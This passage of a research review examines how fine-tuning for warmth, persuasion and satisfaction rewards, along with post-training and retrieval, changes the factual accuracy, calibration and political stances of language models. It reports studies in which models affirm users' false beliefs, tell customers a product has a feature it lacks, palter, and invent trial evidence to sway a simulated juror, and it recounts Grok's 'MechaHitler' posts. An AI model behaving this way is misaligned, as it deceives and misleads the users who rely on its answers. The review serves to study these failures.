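In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Depending on the model and the prompt, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They were always lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of comparisons. Training on these conversations can therefore change a model's manner without making it less accurate.

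Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. In the preprint, the instruction raised Llama-70B's accuracy on unmodified questions by 4.4 points but lowered Qwen-32B's by 4.1 points. When the user stated a false belief, the instruction lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 9.3 points.

The Llama models declined fewer medical questions after warmth training, which may explain part of their result. On three of the four tests, the researchers left refusals out of the scoring. The preprint's counts show that the original Llama-70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 50. The warm version thus answered several hundred prompts that the original had declined, and these may have been harder. Even if it got all of them wrong, they would add only about 4 percentage points to its error rate on MedQA. Llama-8B changed in much the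 same way, but the other three models rarely declined medical questions before or after training.

### Softer tone or softer claims

The rewritten replies may have differed from the originals in content as well as tone. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve every factual detail, but also to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and give gentle comfort with difficult information. It might have changed "This treatment does not work" to "It makes sense to hope this will help, though the evidence is still limited." A model trained on many such replies would learn to make weaker claims, and the loss of accuracy would come from the data after all. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with their originals.

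The cold-style control addresses part of this worry. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced outright errors, many would have survived into the cold data, yet the cold models did not get worse. The cold rewriting could also have removed vague reassurance, however, so this control is better at ruling out false statements in the warm data than at ruling out weakened ones.

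The model that graded the answers was instructed to mark an answer correct if any part of it contained the right information, so a gentle, hedged, correct answer would usually have passed. In some of the preprint's examples, the warm model did only soften its answer. When asked whether Denver's airport hides a secret headquarters, the warm Llama-8B called the idea speculative, noted the lack of official confirmation and encouraged the user to keep exploring. Other answers are plainly false. The warm Mistral-Small replied that many people believe Hitler did escape to Argentina, and cited declassified documents in support. A softer tone also doesn't explain why warm models got more trivia questions wrong.

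Ibrahim and colleagues' own hypothesis is that the link between warmth and error comes from human writing, in which warm language often accompanies a reluctance to contradict people. If a model has learned this link in pretraining, perfectly accurate examples could still make it less accurate. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's replies to the wage question are warm, and that 70 per cent of the warm replies and 80 per cent of the others give the right figure. Its overall accuracy is

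$$0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.78.$$

If training makes every reply warm but does not change the link between manner and accuracy, accuracy falls to 70 per cent, even though no training example contained a wrong wage. This link is the correlation between truth and manner that, under the earlier formula for the best policy, is an obstacle to separate effects.

No published result yet distinguishes between the two explanations, which call for different fixes. If the rewriting weakened the claims, the developer could fix the data by checking each rewritten reply against its original. If the link comes from pretraining, the developer would also need to add counterexamples, such as warm replies that firmly correct the user.

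### A comparison with unchanged replies

A direct style may itself help a model answer correctly, as it seems to have done for Llama-70B, so cold replies are not a neutral baseline. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, therefore trained models on the original ChatGPT replies as well as on warm rewrites. They used three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model) and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection.

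Training on the unchanged replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Averaged over the three models on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the drop was 6.3 points with unchanged replies and 5.9 points with warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between training on long, casual conversations and testing on single factual questions.

Shi and colleagues' result seriously challenges the warmth study, but the two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, which may have caused a general loss of accuracy large enough to hide any effect of tone. They also tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions. In the warmth study, free-text answers got worse, while scores on the multiple-choice MMLU mostly held steady. Llama-3.1-8B, the only model used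 in both studies, lost almost no accuracy on unmodified questions in the warmth study.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples from datasets that resembled the tests. Warm training now lowered TruthfulQA scores by at most 2 points, but it lowered scores on MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty under pressure, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. When the tone varied with the task, for example direct for mathematics and firm when the user was wrong, MASK scores fell by 8 points for Llama, rose by 20 for Qwen and fell by 6 for DeepSeek. Uniform warmth thus barely changed the models' answers to test questions but made the models less likely to stand by those answers under pressure. This fits the warmth study's finding that the loss tends to grow when a user states a false belief.

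### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Persuasion is a different kind of target because it concerns a reply's effect on the listener. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. A model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate.

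The researchers compared two ways of making Llama-3.1 models more persuasive. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier stage. The second used a reward model to choose, at every turn, the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. This changed the output without changing the Llama models' weights.

| Method | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
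|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Selection by the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |

The method that made the models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. But accuracy rose under the method that failed to increase persuasiveness, perhaps because some of the conversations those models imitated came from stronger models. Training for persuasion therefore did not in itself lower accuracy.

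Two versions of GPT-4o differed much more. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training. OpenAI has not published the details of that training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a preference signal was responsible.

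The most persuasive instruction told models to argue with facts and evidence. Under it, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. If the counts were exactly 25 and 10, a participant would receive 9.5 false claims instead of 2.2, but also 15.5 true ones instead of 7.8. Accuracy may fall because a model asked for more evidence runs out of facts it can state reliably.

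On this account, the errors are a by-product of persuasion and do not contribute to it. To test this, the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. A developer might therefore be able to remove many of the errors without making the model much less persuasive. All these measurements come from models that were trying to win an argument, so they do not show how the same models would answer an ordinary question about the minimum wage.

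### Rewards for satisfaction

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to ordinary preference training, comparing models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. In their simulated shop, the assistant had a list of product features, while the customer could see only the prices. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the cheapest product had it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

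| Information available to the assistant | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 |

Averaged over the three cases, the share of replies that matched the assistant's information fell from 71 to 44 per cent. The comparison is clean because the researchers controlled the facts and used the same scenarios before and after training. The setting also makes the problem more likely, since customers who cannot check the product are happier with good news, and so the reward favours pleasing claims.

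Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These probabilities still tracked the facts, and training had mainly weakened the connection between them and the model's claims. This resembles the pattern predicted for a smaller penalty for error, in which a model asserts more but gives the same probabilities when prompted for them.

Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, paltering was almost twice as strongly associated with poor purchases. A test that checks statements one at a time would miss this harm.

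The evidence beyond the shop is weaker. On two broader sets of prompts, four kinds of misleading language became about 4 to 10 points more common, according to an AI judge. Human raters agreed with one another only a little more than chance about which replies were misleading.

### Rewards for influence

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models using feedback from simulated audiences. A 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, even though the models had explicit instructions to remain truthful.

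In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to act as prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Its prompt included the case's full list of evidence, and another model acted as juror. The main reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, Qwen3-8B raised that probability by 0.86 on average, up from 0.37 before training. It also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one.

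Here false claims did seem to help persuasion, since invented evidence was among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Made-up information was no more persuasive to human participants, however, so simulated audiences may exaggerate how much a model gains by making things up. A developer who uses a simulated audience to supply the reward will train the model to say whatever that audience accepts, including falsehoods that would not persuade real people.

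The list of evidence was in the prompt throughout, as retrieved documents would be, but the models still invented more and more statements. Wei and colleagues also showed the models this list and asked whether particular invented statements were true. Versions from later in training accepted more of the same false statements than earlier versions. Training had mostly changed what the model would claim in the simulated shop, but in the trials it also made the model worse at recognising which claims the evidence supported.

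## How training changes a model's confidence

The studies of warmth and persuasion mostly counted errors. Training can also make a model more misleading without changing its answers, by making it more confident in the wrong ones. Suppose an employer copies a wage from an assistant into the payroll if the assistant reports at least 90 per cent confidence, and otherwise looks the wage up. On 60 questions, the assistant reports 70 per cent confidence, so the employer looks up all 60 wages and finds that the assistant got 42 right. If training had raised its confidence on those questions to 90 per cent and changed nothing else, the employer would have copied 18 wrong wages into the payroll.

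### Measuring overconfidence

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence. It takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, then averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence, of which 70 per cent are correct, and 40 answers at 60 per cent confidence, of which 60 per cent are correct. Then

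$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.7 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.12.$$

The model is right 66 times in 100. If it had reported 70 per cent confidence in the first group, it would still be right 66 times, but its calibration error would be zero.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence isn't useful. If it attached 66 per cent confidence to all 100 answers and 66 were correct, its error would also be zero, but a user could not tell which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that the result depends on how the answers are grouped, which researchers rarely justify.

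The effect of training on a model's confidence also depends on how researchers measure confidence. They can use token probabilities, such as the probability that "15" comes next after "The minimum wage is", ask the model to state its confidence in words, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give different results. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities. Users normally see only the text, so findings about token probabilities may not apply to the confidence users see. Token probabilities still matter in systems that use them to decide when to search or when to pass a question to a person.

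### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early comparison of a model's confidence before and after post-training, which covers everything OpenAI did to the model after pretraining. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

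Reinforcement learning from human feedback barely changed the model's knowledge. The model averaged 73.7 per cent on multiple-choice exam questions before the training and 74.0 per cent after. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, improved a great deal. A developer who measured only accuracy would have seen some benefit and no harm.

Kalai and colleagues explain why pretrained models tend to start out well calibrated. Suppose a sentence continues one way 70 per cent of the time and another way 30 per cent of the time. Pretraining penalizes a model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the continuation that occurred. A model that gives the common continuation 90 per cent has an average penalty of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for a model that gives it 70 per cent. Pretraining therefore pushes confidence towards the true frequency. If simply scaling a model's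 probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty, further training can easily lower it.

Early evidence suggested that the miscalibration caused by later training was easy to correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained on human feedback looked very miscalibrated, but that adjusting its temperature largely fixed this on several tests. The adjustment divides the model's raw scores by a constant, here 2.5, before converting them to probabilities. With two possible answers, it lowers 95 per cent confidence to about 76 per cent. Since the same constant worked across tests, training seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence fairly evenly instead of scrambling it. The paper warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

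Developers have since published little that would settle this question for leading models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports released with nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller open models.

### Why preference training can make a model too sure

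*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration of four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about medicine, science and general knowledge. Calibration errors ranged from 0.14 for Vicuna to 0.20 for Mistral, mostly because the models were too confident.

The researchers deliberately picked models with poor calibration, so these figures show how bad the problem can be but not how common it is. They left out Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent. One of the four models, Vicuna, may not have had preference training. The paper classes it as a product of human feedback, but the appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations shared by users.

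The explanation that Xiao and colleagues offer is "preference collapse", in which a trained model favours one reply over another by more than raters do. The earlier formula for the best policy shows how this can happen. Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give the wage as 14 or 15 dollars, and a fraction $q$ of raters prefer the reply with 15. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that reply's lead in reward is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so after training

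$$\frac{\pi^{*}(15)}{\pi^{*}(14)} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If 70 per cent of raters choose 15 dollars and $\beta = 1$, the model gives that figure 70 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 84 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9 per cent. Even if the raters' votes were a fair measure of the evidence, a weak penalty for moving away from the base policy (a small $\beta$) would make the model nearly certain where raters only moderately agreed.

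Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency makes the model put nearly all its probability on one letter in a multiple-choice test, whether or not that answer is correct. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not vary the amount of collapse to see whether overconfidence changed with it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, came closer to such a test. They started from the fact that direct preference optimization has no natural stopping point when each pair of replies has only one recorded choice. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the chosen reply's lead over the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so every further pass through the data widens the lead.

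They then ran ten passes of preference optimization on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Between the first pass and the tenth, its calibration error on factual questions rose from 0.28 to 0.41 and its accuracy fell from 47.6 to 42.9 per cent. Because the data and method stayed the same, this is good evidence that prolonged preference optimization can itself damage calibration. However, the ten passes were meant as a stress test, and a Qwen model did not develop the same runaway leads.

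Ordinary amounts of preference training have had mixed effects. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models just before and after reinforcement learning on preferences. In Mistral 7B, calibration error on direct answers rose slightly on all three tests, by at most 0.014. In Llama 3 8B, it fell on all three tests when the model reasoned step by step. The largest fall was on school mathematics, from 0.44 to 0.26, while accuracy rose from 55 to 74 per cent. Those numbers are consistent with a model that was almost completely confident both times and got more answers right the second time, so calibration error can fall without the model becoming more cautious.

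### Following one model through its training

Huang and colleagues wanted to find out which stage of training makes a model more confident in its wrong answers. They tested four published versions of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the answer's tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. They also measured the entropy of the first token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options.

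| Stage just completed | Confident errors | Wrong answers as a share of all confident answers (%) | Entropy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 4.1 | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8.0 | 2.82 |
| Direct preference optimization | 621 | 11.6 | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 852 | 13.5 | 1.94 |

If a model is well calibrated, no more than 5 per cent of the answers it gives with at least 95 per cent confidence should be wrong. The pretrained model met that standard, but its error rate on such answers rose with each later stage of training.

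Preference optimization accounts for 46 per cent of the total rise in confident errors, and the final stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, accounts for 29 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the largest share of the total fall in entropy, at 48 per cent, followed by preference optimization at 40 per cent. Human preferences are therefore not the only source of the problem in this model, and their share depends on the measure. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so the final stage might have had a different effect without preference training.

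Across five other pairs of models, Huang and colleagues found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors in the finished chat model as in its pretrained version. Every pair showed an increase, but its exact size is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent about whether accuracy rose or fell. Resampling, or asking the same question again, was also less useful for detecting mistakes in the finished models, which repeated the same false answer in 68 per cent of confident errors.

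Part of the increase depends on the chat format, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. When the researchers removed the format and gave three chat models plain text to complete, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral, from 637 to 108 in Llama 3 and from 924 to 378 in Qwen. The researchers attribute most of the overconfidence to changed weights, but removing the format eliminated 49 to 85 per cent of the increase over the pretrained models. The effects of weights and format are hard to separate, because training also teaches a model how to behave in a chat. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe related work in which chat models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own output than in the same answer from the user.

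### Rewards for correct answers

A reward for verifiably correct answers involves no raters and no taste for confident prose, yet it can also favour overconfidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the evidence gives the likelier one a probability $p$ of being right. If the model gives that answer with probability $q$, its expected score is

$$S(q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad S'(q) = 2p - 1.$$

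When $p$ is above one half, the expected score rises with $q$, so the best choice is $q = 1$. With $p = 0.7$, a model that gives the likelier answer 70 per cent of the time scores 0.58, while a model that always gives it scores 0.70. But the second model assigns its answers a token probability of 1 when only 70 per cent of them are right, so its calibration error is 0.3. The pretraining penalty, by contrast, is lowest at $q = p$.

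In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed this pressure when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table shows results for five problem sets before and after training. The last column covers only groups of answers in which confidence exceeded accuracy.

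| Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 49.0 → 60.4 | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 |
| Stated in words | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 |

Training made token probabilities more overconfident, even though it reduced their overall calibration error. Stated confidence improved on both measures. Software that reads token probabilities would therefore have encountered more overconfidence, while a user who asked for a percentage would have received a somewhat more reliable one. The size of the rise in overconfidence is uncertain because the reported overconfidence often exceeds total calibration error, which is impossible under the formula printed in the paper.

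Ma and colleagues also prove that, when a model is already overconfident, a small training step towards higher accuracy conflicts with a step towards better calibration. The proof assumes that the model tends to be more confident in its correct replies than in its incorrect ones. Making the correct replies more likely then raises average confidence, which is already too high. This is the same kind of gradient conflict described earlier between accuracy and conduct, but here both goals concern facts.

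### Scores that favour guessing

Most benchmarks reward guessing because of the same disregard for uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues describe how this affects competition between models. If two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and would guess a quarter of the other 40 correctly, one that admits ignorance on those 40 scores 60, while one that always guesses scores 70. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the guessing model first, even though it makes 30 false statements.

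"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below a reply with made-up facts. The paper argues that a separate test penalizing false statements would have little influence while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

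The argument explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it sounds sure. A model could guess a birthday and add that it is probably wrong, and most benchmarks would give it the same score as a confident guess. Such scoring doesn't reward reporting doubt, but it doesn't directly reward false confidence either. False confidence must therefore have another cause, such as the gain from always choosing the most likely answer, or raters who dislike hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to uncertain ones, and that reward models learn this bias.

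### Human preferences or optimization in general

If overconfidence comes mostly from raters preferring confident answers, it is truly a cross-effect of preference training, and better instructions to raters should reduce it. If it comes from optimizing any score that ignores uncertainty, a developer who rewarded only factual correctness would have much the same problem. The Qwen3-8B results show that token probabilities can become more overconfident without human preferences. The repeated passes on Mistral show that preference optimization can cause overconfidence too, but they don't show whether the raters' preferences or the unlimited objective was responsible.

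*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence of training stages cannot separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones. Separating them requires training copies of the same model in parallel. The paper does this to study values, starting with supervised fine-tuning and then comparing five paths: no further training, preference optimization alone, reinforcement learning alone, and both methods in each order.

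A test of how training labels affect confidence would have to use the same training method throughout, because preference optimization and reinforcement learning differ in more than their labels. An experimenter could make three copies of a fine-tuned model and train them on the same pairs of correct and incorrect replies, with confident and hedged versions of each reply. The first copy would learn from raters' choices, the second from labels that mark only which reply is correct, and the third from labels that also penalize confident errors more than hedged ones. All three would need to end up equally far from the starting model, because a larger change can itself sharpen a model's probabilities.

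Suppose calibration error starts at 0.04 and rises to 0.16 with raters' choices and to 0.12 with correctness labels, but does not rise with the third set. Correctness labels would then produce two thirds of the rise seen with raters' choices, and the remaining third would reflect something particular to the raters. The experimenter should measure both stated confidence and token probabilities, since the two moved in opposite directions in Qwen3-8B.

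### Confidence with retrieved passages

Retrieval can make a model's confidence more reliable without changing its weights, as long as it finds the right passage. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models simple factual questions with different mixtures of supporting and irrelevant passages. They used the Brier score, the average of $(\text{confidence} - \text{outcome})^2$, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The table shows results for a Llama model on English questions.

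| Passages in the prompt | Stated confidence | Agreement between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| One supporting, nine irrelevant | 0.208 | 0.026 |
| Five supporting, five irrelevant | 0.023 | 0.010 |

One supporting passage greatly improved both scores, even among nine distractors. With only irrelevant passages, agreement between answers predicted correctness less well, but stated confidence predicted it better. On Chinese questions, a Qwen model also did much better with one supporting passage, and irrelevant passages made little difference to either score.

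Much of the improvement may come from more accurate answers. Suppose a model always reports 90 per cent confidence. If half its answers are right, its Brier score is 0.41. If retrieval makes 95 per cent of them right, the score falls to 0.05, although the model's confidence still does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A user still benefits because the stated confidence now roughly matches the accuracy, but this benefit disappears when the search fails. Zhou and colleagues also left refusals out of these scores, and the models refused more often when every passage was irrelevant, so the rows cover slightly different questions.

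Search can also help a model report how confident other people are. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to assign the correct confidence level to scientific claims. Its accuracy rose from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent when it could search the web. But the task tests whether a model can find or infer the right label, and a model could do that well and still be far too sure of its own answers.

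## How retrieved arguments change a model's stances

Retrieval, too, can affect values as well as factual accuracy, because a search about raising the minimum wage will return opinion pieces and think tank papers along with the statistics. If retrieval did not affect values, the assistant's view of an increase would depend on the facts in these documents, not on which side had written most of them.

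### Human-written arguments on 107 issues

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested models on 107 debates from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments for and against contested positions in the United States. The issues range from gun control to whether golf is a sport. ProCon supplied about 1,000 arguments, which people had written for human readers.

The wording of a question can itself change a model's stance. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models shifted towards the user's position when the question contained loaded terms or premises, or when the user stated an ideology. Triedman and Shmatikov therefore phrased each question in six neutral ways, swapped the order of the two positions in half of them, and required the model to choose the one it supported. Each model answered first without arguments, then with arguments that were balanced,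 split three to one, or all on one side. The researchers simulated retrieval by putting these arguments directly in the prompt, so the experiment shows how models use documents once a search has found them.

Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two sizes of Llama 3.1 answered questions on all 107 issues. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini on only ten issues, chosen because the first five models disagreed about them.

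Models' stances generally moved towards the side with more arguments, and moved further when the set was more one-sided. Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always favoured removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2 per cent of the time after reading only arguments against. When arguments for removal outnumbered those against by three to one, it favoured removal 93.3 per cent of the time, and when the ratio was reversed, it opposed removal 59.4 per cent of the time.

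For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument shifted answers on at least one issue by more than 50 points. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, always gave unfavourable answers about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when it was given only arguments against the law. When the set included one argument in favour, unfavourable answers fell to 6.7 per cent.

The overall results are less dramatic than these examples. Without arguments, models gave the same answer at least 95 per cent of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. All five models in the full test had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not change their stances. Triedman and Shmatikov also scored each model from 0 to 100, counting only shifts that reversed its usual answer and giving extra weight to reversals after balanced arguments. If the score works as in their numerical example,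 a model that always sided with the majority of its documents, and kept its original view when they were balanced, would score between about 17 and 33. The five models scored between 5.2 and 7.1. Grok 3 scored highest on the ten-issue test, at 10.6, 39 per cent above the median.

Four models sometimes shifted their stances in the opposite direction from the arguments they were given. One-sided arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to support a ban, by 12.2 points. Most of these shifts were small, averaging between 1 and 6 points depending on the model. Claude Opus 4 had the most, 26, because it often refused to take sides until it saw some arguments.

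When given no arguments, Opus 4 declined to choose on 83 per cent of trials about gun control, 74 per cent about reparations for slavery and 38 per cent about legal abortion. Any set of arguments, including a balanced one, nearly eliminated these refusals. The arguments may have changed the apparent task from stating a political opinion to judging a debate. Persuasion cannot explain the drop, since a balanced set gives no reason to prefer either side. The result shows that retrieved text can remove a trained form of caution without arguing against it, though refusals to take sides may work differently from refusals of harmful requests.

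### Newer models and real searches

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested newer models with a working retriever. They asked 210 questions on 42 contested topics, and the retriever chose five documents for each question from a collection of more than 50,000. The researchers then added 588 documents, written by a language model, that each argued for one side. Human reviewers checked 252 of these and judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources.

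Another model classified each answer as supporting the position (+1), neutral (0) or opposing it (−1). Before the researchers added any documents, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.043. The table shows the averages when the added documents made up about 19 per cent of the debate material on each topic.

| Model | Documents added in favour | Documents added against |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 |
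| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 |

The two columns for Opus 4.8 differ by about 0.70, the same change that would result if 35 per cent of its answers switched from opposition to support. On average, the researchers had added fewer than two of the five documents it saw for each question. Its answers shifted measurably in both directions even when the added documents made up only 6 per cent of the debate material.

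The prompt told the models to answer using only the retrieved documents, so some of this shift comes from following that instruction. That explanation applies less well to MILLSTONE, which asked models which position they supported.

Models might also agree with one-sided documents because they tend to agree with whatever is in the prompt. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested this on 30 historical, political and religious questions. When shown a list of short arguments for one answer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave that answer on 60 per cent of the questions, up from 13 per cent. But across all five models and all the ways of asking, most opinions did not change. Replacing the arguments with ones about a different question weakened the effect, so their content mattered.

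Retrieved documents can also influence a reader without the model taking a side. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles about the same event and asked ordinary questions about it. They traced which facts appeared in the answers, especially accurate facts that one outlet had selected in a way that might sway readers. Models repeated such facts more from some political leanings than from others. Newer and larger models were no less biased, although the leaning they favoured changed from one generation to the next. The labels for slanted facts are somewhat uncertain because human annotators agreed only moderately on them.

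### Articles about COVID-19 treatments

Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence from medical texts in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*. They used vocabulary patterns in 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19 to identify several kinds of discourse. One kind promoted disputed treatments such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, and another discussed the pandemic's effects on mental health. Four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions with and without passages from these articles.

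The researchers measured how similar the answers were to the source texts, on a scale where identical texts score 1. With retrieval, average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87 for the texts promoting disputed treatments and from 0.73 to 0.83 for those on mental health. It stayed at 0.78 for texts about research ethics. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which results were statistically significant with the basic prompt.

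An answer can resemble the retrieved articles without agreeing with them. One that described the case for hydroxychloroquine and then rejected it would share much of the articles' subject matter and vocabulary. The basic prompt also instructed models to use only the retrieved passages and ignore prior knowledge, so a model that followed it could hardly avoid resembling its sources. And because whether a drug reduces deaths is a question of fact, a model that accepted the articles' claims would have become less accurate, but its values might not have changed.

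Salari and colleagues also tried a prompt that described an ideology and told the model to answer in line with it. With this prompt, Gemini switched from rejecting a treatment based on hydroxychloroquine to calling it promising, even without retrieved articles. An instruction alone can therefore cause a change that an experimenter might attribute to retrieved documents.

### Grok in July 2025

Instructions and existing user posts both contributed to a failure of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI operates on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language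 model.

According to a more specific part of the statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread instead of responding responsibly or refusing.

According to xAI, existing posts influenced Grok's answers, and its conduct changed without any change to its weights. But the posts came from the conversation Grok was joining, not from a search that returned extremist documents. xAI's statement also doesn't show what effect the posts would have had without the instruction to follow them. PolitiFact reports that Musk emphasized users' influence instead, saying Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

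### Changed beliefs and changed weights

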